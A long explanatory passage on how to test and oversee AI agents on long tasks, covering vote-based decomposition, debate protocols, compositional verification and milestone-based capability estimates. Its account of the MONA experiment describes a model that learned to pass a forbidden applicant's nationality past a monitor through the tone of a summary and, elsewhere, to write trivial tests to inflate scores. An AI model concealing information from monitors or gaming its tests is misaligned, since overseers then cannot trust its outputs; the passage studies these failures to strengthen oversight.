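The prompt gave the models a correct strategy. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can devise one, and that a short program could solve the puzzle. In preliminary experiments, they also had models vote on how to divide a problem, and they call the results on multiplying large numbers promising.

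The puzzle's state is also compact, since the positions of 20 disks and the last move contain everything needed for the next call. A database migration has no such description. In session 19, the agent may need to know that leading zeros matter, that a price column is in euros, or why it copied the billing table in session 6, and somebody has to decide in advance which of these facts to pass on.

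A wrong vote is harmless in the puzzle because the system counts the votes before it moves a disk. Agents could vote on a proposed database command in the same way, but an agent often has to run a command to find out whether it was right.

The assumption most likely to fail elsewhere is that voting can correct the errors. If a model is right only 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree, requiring a lead of three votes picks the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of six picks it only 8% of the time. *LEAD* found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces have to swap places. Models almost never erred on most moves, but on large boards o4-mini and GPT-5.2 consistently got a few moves wrong more than half the time, so more votes could not help. The hard moves often differed from model to model, so a vote among several models might help.

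A tester can easily miss such steps. In a task of 1,000 steps, a model might always be right on 995 and right 40% of the time on the other five. Its average success rate is 99.7%, and from that average the formula predicts almost certain success with a lead of three votes. The real chance of success is below one in 1,000. Even when the working system is split exactly like the test, the tester needs the success rate of each kind of step, not just the average.

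Errors were not fully independent in Towers of Hanoi either. One move took 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models samples that sometimes all fail together, and finds that adding more samples cannot push the failure rate below the rate of these shared failures. If a model errs on 1% of steps and a tenth of those errors are shared, voting leaves an error on one step in 1,000. At that rate, 32 sessions would all succeed 97% of the time, but a run of a million moves would almost certainly fail.

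Results on less regular tasks have been modest. In *DIANOIA* (2026), voting among five samples gained 2.0 percentage points on short Python problems and 0.5 points on a test of calling software functions. One reason is that two correct programs rarely have identical text, so the votes for correct answers are split. *DIANOIA* proposes running the candidate programs and choosing one by the results. The paper is promoting its own method, but its objection to counting identical answers applies to most of what agents write, including migration scripts.

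*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) is a pilot study of an office task, working out how value-added tax applies to a transaction. The task requires five decisions, starting with how to classify the transaction, and the study varies how many agents share them. It does not assume that more agents are better, because a wrong classification can cause errors in every later decision and each handover is another chance for a mistake.

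### Splitting the training

Meyerson and colleagues also expect splitting to make AI safer, since a call given only one small step is easier to confine and audit, and separate calls have less chance to work together. Their experiment did not test this. There is reason to doubt it, because in an experiment at Google DeepMind a model learned to pass forbidden information through a monitored handover.

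Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to decide on invented loan applications in two steps. First the model rewrote the application without the applicant's nationality, and a second model penalised any mention of it. Then the first model accepted or rejected the applicant after reading only the rewritten text. The researchers had designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

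They first used ordinary reinforcement learning, which credits each action with later rewards as well as its own. The model scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality, and it almost never triggered the penalty. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher, labeled "accept" in the data, the summary described the job as stable. For an English teacher with identical finances, labeled "reject", it raised concerns about the small disposable income and said the employment history should be verified. A judge who read the steps separately would probably pass both, since the summary does not mention nationality and the decision fits the summary.

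*MONA* stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and it cuts the training into steps too. Ordinary training favours actions that lead to a high value of

reward now + all later rewards

whereas *MONA* favours actions with a high value of

reward now + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task, made without seeing the outcome. The model that writes the summary then gets no credit for a good decision in the second step, so training does not reward it for hiding the nationality. In the experiment, the decisions no longer depended on nationality. Both versions of the training used the same rewards and monitor, and differed only in whether credit from the second step reached the first.

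The monitor probably did not cause the concealment. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model trained in the ordinary way still left nationality out and encoded it in the tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

*MONA* lowers the model's score. In the loan task, the model still reached about the best score possible without nationality, so it lost only the part of the score that came from using information it was not supposed to use. In another task, the model wrote tests and then a program that had to pass them. Ordinary training led to trivial tests, high scores and bad programs, while *MONA* led to lower scores and better programs. *MONA* can also keep a model from learning a good plan if the overseer does not see its value. Farquhar and colleagues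 give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts took for a blunder and later called brilliant. A model trained with *MONA* would be unlikely to learn such a move. The researchers advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' misbehaviour.

The method also requires the overseer to predict how useful an action will be without using its actual or simulated outcome. When Farquhar and colleagues instead had a frozen model finish the task and based approval on the score of its decision, the summaries conveyed nationality again. An overseer of the migration who approves a step because the finished database looks right would make the same mistake.

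*MONA* does not prevent cheating that fits into one step, such as a program that returns the answers its tests expect. It also does not prevent accidents, so an agent could still copy, round and replace the billing table without a plan. The evidence from language models comes from two-step tasks, and Farquhar and colleagues studied longer sequences only in a small grid world.

### Errors that pass every local check

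The whole can be wrong even when every piece passes its check, if each check relies on the piece before it. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem when they trained GPT-3 to summarise novels. The model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and repeated this until it had one summary of the book.

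People trained the model by writing and comparing summaries at the different levels. Reading and summarising a whole book took a person over 13 hours, more than 50 times as long as one of these small tasks. To save time, people checked each summary only against the text the model had been given. Above the lowest level, that text was a set of summaries written by a model, so a higher summary that repeated an error from one of them counted as accurate.

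Wu and colleagues then had people read 40 newly published books and rate the finished summaries. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven, but the average rating was well below that of human summaries, and below the model's ratings on any of the separate summarising tasks. Wu and colleagues attribute this second gap to errors that accumulated from level to level.

A model given only a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, in which somebody asks the main character for her hand, reported a proposal of marriage. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. Information can also be lost when summaries are themselves summarized. Wu and colleagues imagine a novel in which resentment builds through details too minor for any chapter summary, so the final summary misses the book's main theme. Session reports could likewise omit the weak signs of a threat spread across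 many sessions.

They considered letting people consult the original text but decided against it because the models could read only a little text at once and the task would have become more complicated. A company can avoid the problem in its database migration if each check compares the new database with the old one rather than with the previous session's report.

### A false step that nobody can find

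Sometimes there is nothing to compare the result with, and people have to judge an argument for it. *Debate*, a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, splits up that judgment. Two models argue for opposite answers. One breaks its answer into smaller claims, the other disputes one of them as false, and they repeat this with the disputed claim until a person can check what remains. Irving and colleagues hoped that a person could judge an enormous argument by checking one small part of it.

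In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe how this failed when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but could only say that each step had a small chance of being false.

They illustrate this with a very large number, RSA-2048. The honest debater has a test that proves the number has smaller prime factors but does not reveal them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor, and no known method can do this in a reasonable time. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard, but the physics arguments contained no such warning.

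Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. A judge who checks 100 of them at random misses the false one 90% of the time. When that happens, the judge can't distinguish the argument from a correct one of the same length, so rejecting all such arguments would also mean rejecting true conclusions.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond by changing each side's task. A prover breaks the answer into claims, and an estimator only states how likely each claim is to be true. The prover must then pick a claim and say whether its estimated probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim, and a person judges the last one.

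Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. The prover's reward depends on the size of that error, so the prover gains little from an argument whose flaw it cannot find. Under the old rules, the honest side lost because it could not point to the flaw.

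Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it can correctly answer every claim in its own argument and the argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each claim's answer changes with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε, for some fairly small ρ. Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two thirds of the studies did, ρ is 4.

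The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as an error on the side of safety. The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that grows very quickly with the number of claims per round. One term in their bound is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. These are mathematical results about an idealised game. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, which the July 2026 version corrects with a new definition of stability.

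The stability assumption is hard to meet for a long task in which any mistake makes the whole task fail. If the migration is correct only when all 32 subtasks are, and the argument simply lists them, then ρ is 32, the highest value possible for 32 claims. An argument from overlapping evidence is more stable. For example, the company could compare row counts, customer balances and a random sample of invoices with the old database, and accept the migration if most of these comparisons agree. But the company could then accept the migration even if one comparison had found the altered bills.

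## Which claims about oversight need whole episodes

A tester has run all 32 migration subtasks separately and seen no failure. Whether this supports a claim about the whole migration depends on how the subtasks interact. Software engineers have long had the same problem. A large program can reach too many states for a computer to check them all, so engineers check its parts and use the results to reason about the whole. *Compositional Verification in Linear-Time Temporal Logic* (2000) traces their usual method, *assume-guarantee reasoning*, to the early 1980s.

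### When results on the parts add up

In assume-guarantee reasoning, the engineer writes down what each part assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees while the assumption holds. Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, gives a rule that joins two parts through an intermediate statement, I:

- If P holds, part 1 guarantees I.
- If I holds, part 2 guarantees Q.
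- Therefore, if P holds, the two parts together guarantee Q.

In the migration, let I be the statement that every customer number in the new table matches the old one character for character. Subtask 4 starts from an intact old table (P) and must guarantee I. Subtask 19 assumes I and must guarantee that every order still belongs to the right customer (Q). If both subtasks meet these requirements and the 14 subtasks in between leave the customer numbers unchanged, Q holds. A check on subtask 4 that only counts rows is too weak to establish I. The tester can find this gap on paper by comparing what the check establishes with what subtask 19 assumes.

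As Barringer, Giannakopoulou and Pasareanu, in *Proof Rules for Automated Compositional Verification through Learning*, explain, a part often works only in particular surroundings, so the engineer also has to show that the rest of the system provides them. Subtask results therefore support a claim about the whole migration under four conditions:

- Each subtask starts from states that the agent itself would reach. A proof covers every state that satisfies the assumption, but a test covers only the states the tester tried.
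- Each subtask guarantees everything that later ones assume.
- The tester can check the required property piece by piece. If the company's shop may be offline for at most 30 minutes in total, a one-minute outage in each of 32 subtasks breaks the limit, although each looks harmless. The tester can solve this by passing a running total from one subtask to the next.
- Nothing unchecked passes between the pieces. Besides the database, an agent may carry over its conversation, its notes, a login or a program still running in the background. In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, even the tone of a summary carried information.

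Assumptions that depend on each other can invalidate the argument. Rushby describes one program that waits until y is 1 before it sets x to 1, and another that waits until x is 1 before it sets y to 1. Each does its job if the other does, but x and y both start at 0, so both programs wait forever. Mutual dependence is harmless if each part relies only on earlier results from the other, because the engineer can then reason forward from the start. Migration sessions work this way if there is a check after each one and somebody also checks the starting database.

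Two parts can also share a fault that doesn't show when each is tested separately. Barringer and colleagues give an abstract example, which could apply to the migration as follows. The system deletes the old database only if two agents both approve, and they should verify the backup first. The tester tries each agent with a partner that always waits for that verification, so no early deletion occurs. In the real migration, both agents approve too soon and the system deletes the old database before the backup is verified. A team makes the same mistake if it tests its agent with a careful reviewer and its reviewer with a careful agent, then uses the two together.

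Developers can state an agent's assumptions and guarantees explicitly in a contract. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) does this for tool calls. In its example, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. An excessive refund then counts against the agent only if the service supplied valid information.

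Similar reasoning applies to tests on agents, which yield failure rates rather than proofs. Suppose each of the 32 subtasks fails at most 0.1% of the time, from every starting state and after every history that satisfies its assumption. The migration then fails at most 3.2% of the time, the sum of the 32 limits. An average failure rate of 0.1% over prepared databases does not support this conclusion, because the agent's own work may lead mostly to databases on which it does badly.

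*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers and concludes that competence at subtasks does not reliably add up to success on whole tasks. It cites 2025 research in which web agents with success rates of 40% to 50% on short versions of a task could fall below 10% when the same task came within a longer history. It also cites a weaker piece of evidence, that GPT-4 produced a travel plan meeting all requirements in only 0.6% of cases, although it met individual requirements far more often. An agent that meets each of ten unrelated requirements 60% of the time would also meet all ten in 0.6% of cases, so the low figure alone doesn't show that the requirements interfere with each other.

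### The smallest record that could refute a claim

Even a perfect set of subtask tests cannot support every claim, because some claims are about more than what happens within a single subtask. A useful way to sort claims is by how much of the record someone would need to disprove each one.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) distinguishes two kinds of property that a program's run can have. A *safety property* (the term is narrower here than in "AI safety") forbids some bad event. If a run violates it, the violation happens at an identifiable point, and nothing later can undo it. A *liveness property* requires a good event to happen eventually, so no unfinished run can violate it. The paper proves that every property of a single run is a combination of one safety property and one liveness property.

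"The agent never alters billing records" is a safety property, and a log that ends at the first alteration is enough to refute it. "The agent eventually reports every rejected record" is a liveness property, because an agent that hasn't reported a record by the third hour may still do so. In practice the migration ends after eight hours, so the log of the whole episode can refute the claim that the agent reported every rejected record by the end, but the log of a subtask in the third hour can't.

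A violation can happen in one step even when the evidence for it is spread over several. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the example of a system that must not write to the network after reading from a file. The network write breaks the rule, but a judge who sees only that step can't tell whether the system had already read a file. Access rights are easier to check because the judge needs to see only the operation and the rights that applied just before it.

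Clarkson and Schneider mainly study claims that no single run can refute, which they call *hyperproperties*. An example is the claim that response time averaged over all runs is below one second. One slow run would disprove the claim that every run averages below one second, but not this one, because other runs may be fast enough to compensate. Strictly speaking, no finite number of runs can disprove the claim about all runs, because later runs could always bring the average down, so testers have to settle for a level of confidence.

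Other hyperproperties concern what several runs reveal together. Suppose somebody splits a password into 32 parts, and each of 32 migrations writes a different part to a public log. Each log looks harmless, but anyone who reads all 32 has the password. Clarkson and Schneider show that if k runs are enough to refute such a claim, an engineer can combine k runs into one record and check it for an ordinary safety property. No fixed k is enough for a claim about passwords split into any number of parts. Finkbeiner's *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) surveys the formal languages that researchers have since developed for such claims.

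Testing whether an agent behaves the same with and without monitoring also requires comparing runs. If a program always responds identically to the same input, one difference between a monitored and an unmonitored run is enough to refute the claim that it behaves the same. Agents vary from run to run even when the monitoring doesn't change, so the tester has to compare how often a behavior occurs across many monitored and many unmonitored runs.

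The table applies this test to nine claims. One comes from the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people answered questions with help from an unreliable assistant.

| Oversight claim | Smallest record that could refute it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A filter blocks every command that deletes a table | One step | The command and its result show whether the filter failed |
| The agent acts only within its access rights | One step, with the rights that applied at the time | Nothing else affects whether the agent had permission |
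| A monitor prevents customer data from leaving the network | The steps from reading the data to sending it | The last step may not show where the data came from |
| The agent still obeys the billing rule after compaction | The steps from the instruction to an action that breaks it, including the compaction | A shorter record would omit either the rule or its loss |
| The agent reports every rejected record by the end | A whole episode | Until the end, the agent can still send a missing report |
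| A judge with the complete record catches every harmful combination of steps | A whole episode and the judge's verdict | The steps can be hours apart |
| In the sandwiching experiment, people with the assistant did better than either did alone | Many complete answers from people with the assistant, people alone and the assistant alone | The claim compares averages, so one wrong answer cannot refute it |
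| The agent behaves the same with and without monitoring | Many episodes of each kind | A single difference may be chance |
| Fewer than 3% of migrations alter billing records | Many episodes | One altered record is compatible with a low rate |

To make the sandwiching claim about database migrations, a researcher would need many complete supervised migrations instead of multiple-choice answers.

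Testing a claim may also take a long run, even if a short record could refute it. One command that deletes a table is enough to show that the filter failed, but the agent may not try to delete one until the sixth hour.

### 3,200 subtasks or 100 episodes

Suppose a team has 800 hours of running time. It can run 100 complete eight-hour migrations, or it can run each of a migration's 32 fifteen-minute subtasks 100 times, for a total of 3,200 runs. Suppose also that it sees no failures either way.

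If each migration independently fails with probability F, all 100 test migrations succeed with probability (1 − F)¹⁰⁰. This is 5% when F is 2.95%, and lower when F is higher. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of migrations fail.

If the subtasks fail with probabilities p₁ to p₃₂, all 3,200 tests succeed with probability

[(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₃₂)]¹⁰⁰

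If failures don't depend on what happened earlier in the episode, the expression in square brackets equals 1 − F, the chance that a whole migration succeeds. The bound is then exactly the same, 2.95%, even if some subtasks are much riskier than others. The 3,200 tests put the average failure rate per subtask below about 0.09%, but a migration can fail at any of its 32 subtasks.

The bound from the subtasks, unlike the one from whole migrations, assumes that failures don't depend on history. Suppose an agent starts deleting records freely once its history contains 50 deletions, and this happens in 20% of migrations. The team would never see this failure in 3,200 fresh subtasks, but the chance that it would appear in none of 100 whole migrations is about two in ten billion.

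Both bounds also assume that the judge detects every failure. If a judge of whole migrations detects only half of the failures, 100 clean verdicts show only that the failure rate is below about 5.9%, rather than 3%. If a judge of subtasks detects 90%, the bound from the 3,200 subtasks is about 3.3%. The subtasks can therefore give the tighter bound when long records are harder to judge, as long as failures don't depend on history.

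A team can also concentrate short tests on a subtask it suspects is weak. Suppose one database in 500 has a date format that breaks the date conversion. A test on 100 migrations, each with a different database, has an 18% chance of including such a database. If the team suspects the date conversion and tests that subtask on 3,200 different databases, the chance is 99.8%. If it spreads the 3,200 tests evenly across the subtasks, only 100 of them convert dates, and the chance is again 18%. The variety of short tests therefore helps most when the team already suspects a particular subtask.

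Subtasks also make faults easier to locate, because an engineer has to examine only the fifteen minutes that failed instead of all eight hours of a migration. With enough computers, the team can run all 3,200 subtasks at once and have the results in fifteen minutes.

A few whole episodes can test the bound from the subtasks. If the team also runs 20 complete migrations and four fail, it should reject the bound, since a true failure rate of 3% would produce four or more failures only about 0.3% of the time. Twenty successes would be much weaker evidence for the bound. They would make a failure rate of 20% unlikely, but an agent that fails 10% of migrations would still complete all 20 about one time in eight.

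### Starting in the middle of a run

Besides running fresh subtasks or complete migrations, testers can save a copy of the whole system during a real run, for example at the end of subtask 18, and start subtask 19 from that copy as often as they like. The copied database contains whatever damage the agent has done. If the tester also copies the context, the agent continues with its own earlier errors and with its instructions as the last summary left them. The judge still has only fifteen minutes of new work to read.

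The copy has to include everything that could affect the next steps, such as logins about to expire, the time of day and programs running in the background. Some things are hard to restore, like an email the agent has already sent to a customer.

A tester who copies only runs that have passed every check so far can estimate how often subtask 19 succeeds after 18 successes, but will leave out runs in which the agent broke something obvious early on. A claim about harm needs those runs, because an agent may be most likely to take a drastic step when its earlier work has gone badly.

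Restarting from the same copies can make the team overestimate how much it has tested. Suppose it saves ten real runs at the end of subtask 18 and restarts each 30 times. It then has 300 results for subtask 19, but from only ten histories. If one run in twenty develops a history that leads to a disaster, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten has such a history. To lower that chance, the team needs more original runs rather than more restarts.

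Supplying an invented history is faster than waiting for the agent to produce one. Researchers used this method to separate the effect of earlier errors from the effect of length. For the migration, a tester could fill the context with 50 deletions and see whether the agent deletes the next rejected record. The database has to match the invented history, or the agent might notice that the records it supposedly deleted are still there.

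A test with an invented history can show how a long or faulty history affects an agent, but it leaves out the process that produces such a history. For example, it can show that after 50 deletions an agent deletes the next record 80% of the time. To know how many migrations are at risk, the company also needs to know how often the agent reaches 50 deletions on its own, which it can measure only with long runs. If the agent does so in one migration in ten, about 8% of migrations have this problem, and if it never does, none have it.

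### Estimating success from milestones

Testers may learn almost nothing from whole episodes of very difficult tasks. If an agent succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs 10,000 runs on average to see one success. This is a problem when testing for dangerous abilities, such as an agent's ability to set up its own infrastructure, because even a low success rate may be unacceptable.

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues proposed a *milestone method* for such tests. They divided a task into ordered milestones, started the agent at each milestone from a prepared state, and estimated the chance of completing the whole task from the results. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, give a simplified version of the formula:

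P(task) = P(milestone 1) × P(milestone 2 | milestone 1) × … × P(milestone n | milestone n−1)

If a task has four milestones and the agent passes each one 10% of the time, it completes one task in 10,000. A tester who does 100 complete runs has a 99% chance of seeing no successes. With 100 runs at each milestone, the tester would see about ten successes at each and could multiply the four success rates to estimate the rate for the whole task. This estimate has a typical error of about 64%, but it is far more informative than seeing no successes in 100 complete runs. Højmark and colleagues prove that the milestone estimate varies no more than the direct one when each milestone gets as many runs as there would be complete runs.

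They also compared the estimates with actual success rates on ten tasks, mostly using GPT-4o. The tasks involved the command line, Python code, logic and mathematics, and each part depended on the result of the one before. They ran the agent 100 times on each complete task and 100 times at each milestone. The method worked well when a complete run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone in the right order. Only one task's success rate then fell outside the 97.5% interval of its estimate. When only the final answer had to be right, seven of the ten success rates fell outside their intervals, and the estimates were consistently too low.

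The estimates were too low because agents can reach the right answer without passing every milestone. Someone debugging a large program, for example, can often start with any of several faults, but the milestone method counts only one route. Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks that suited the method, so they expected the error to be larger on most real tasks.

The consequences of a low estimate depend on the claim. A company that underestimates how often its agent finishes the migration is being cautious, but a developer that underestimates how often a model can complete a dangerous task might release a model it should have held back.

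Milestone estimates can also be too high. Phuong and colleagues started each milestone from a correct solution written by a person. Højmark and colleagues started each one from the agent's own successful runs, so their experiment doesn't include any advantage from human-written solutions. In *ChainSWE*, agents repaired far more bugs when they started from correct code than when they started from their own. In estimates for a real task, this advantage could offset or outweigh the effect of routes that the milestones leave out, so the estimates may not always be too low.

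When an agent couldn't pass a milestone at all, Phuong and colleagues let an expert choose among several next actions, ranked by how likely the model was to take them. Choosing action number i multiplied the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). Even if nearly every action was good and the expert always chose the first, each choice halved the estimate, so ten choices reduced it to less than one in 1,000. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were too low for every task and correlated little with the real success rates.

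### What a clean record can establish

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, take up the case where the agent fails every test at every milestone. An agent in use may try again many times, so they ask how likely it is to finish a task within B attempts, where one attempt is one try at one milestone. Suppose the task has k milestones and the agent passes each with a small probability p. When success remains rare, the chance of finishing is about

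B × pᵏ, if every failure sends the agent back to the start

(B × p)ᵏ / k!, if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed

An agent is usually much more likely to finish a task if it can save its progress than if it must pass every milestone in a row. In one of Phuong and colleagues' tests, two Gemini models failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that this record is compatible, at 97.5% confidence, with a pass rate of about 8.8% at every milestone. An agent with that pass rate would pass all four in a row only about once in 16,600 tries. If it could save its progress after each milestone, it would finish after an average of about 45 attempts at single milestones.

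What the same 40 failures show therefore depends on whether the agent keeps its progress between attempts. If every failure erases all progress, they show that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If progress is permanent, the same limit holds for only ten attempts. The gap grows with the number of attempts. To establish a risk of at most one in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-milestone task, a tester would need about 1,200 failed tests if failures erase progress and 16 million if progress is permanent. Saved progress and retries can make a company's migration more reliable, but they also make a dangerous task easier to complete.

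These results are mathematical and depend on two assumptions that the milestone tests do not check. The first, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the *transport assumption*, is that the agent in use is never more likely to pass a milestone than it was in the tests, whatever has happened before. The second is that the agent cannot skip milestones or take another route, and this assumption failed in Højmark and colleagues' experiment.

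A shared cause can violate the transport assumption even if the average pass rates match. Suppose an agent finds an administrator's password at the start of 1% of its runs, and passes both milestones of a task if it has the password but fails both otherwise. If the tester starts a new run for every test, the agent passes each milestone 1% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of one in 10,000 for the whole task, but the real rate is one in 100.

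A shared cause of failure would not undermine the calculation with 3,200 subtasks in this way, because clustered failures leave more migrations with no failures at all. Strictly, that bound requires only that each subtask fails no more often in real migrations than in the tests. A dangerous task requires every milestone to succeed, so successes that occur together make completing the whole task more likely. A calculation that gives a cautious estimate of an agent's reliability can therefore underestimate its dangerous abilities.

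A tester can check part of the transport assumption by running the same milestone from a prepared state and from states saved in the agent's own runs. If the agent passes more often from its own states, the assumption is false. But testers most need the milestone method on tasks where the agent never passes the first milestone, and on those tasks it never reaches the second by itself, so there are no saved states to compare.
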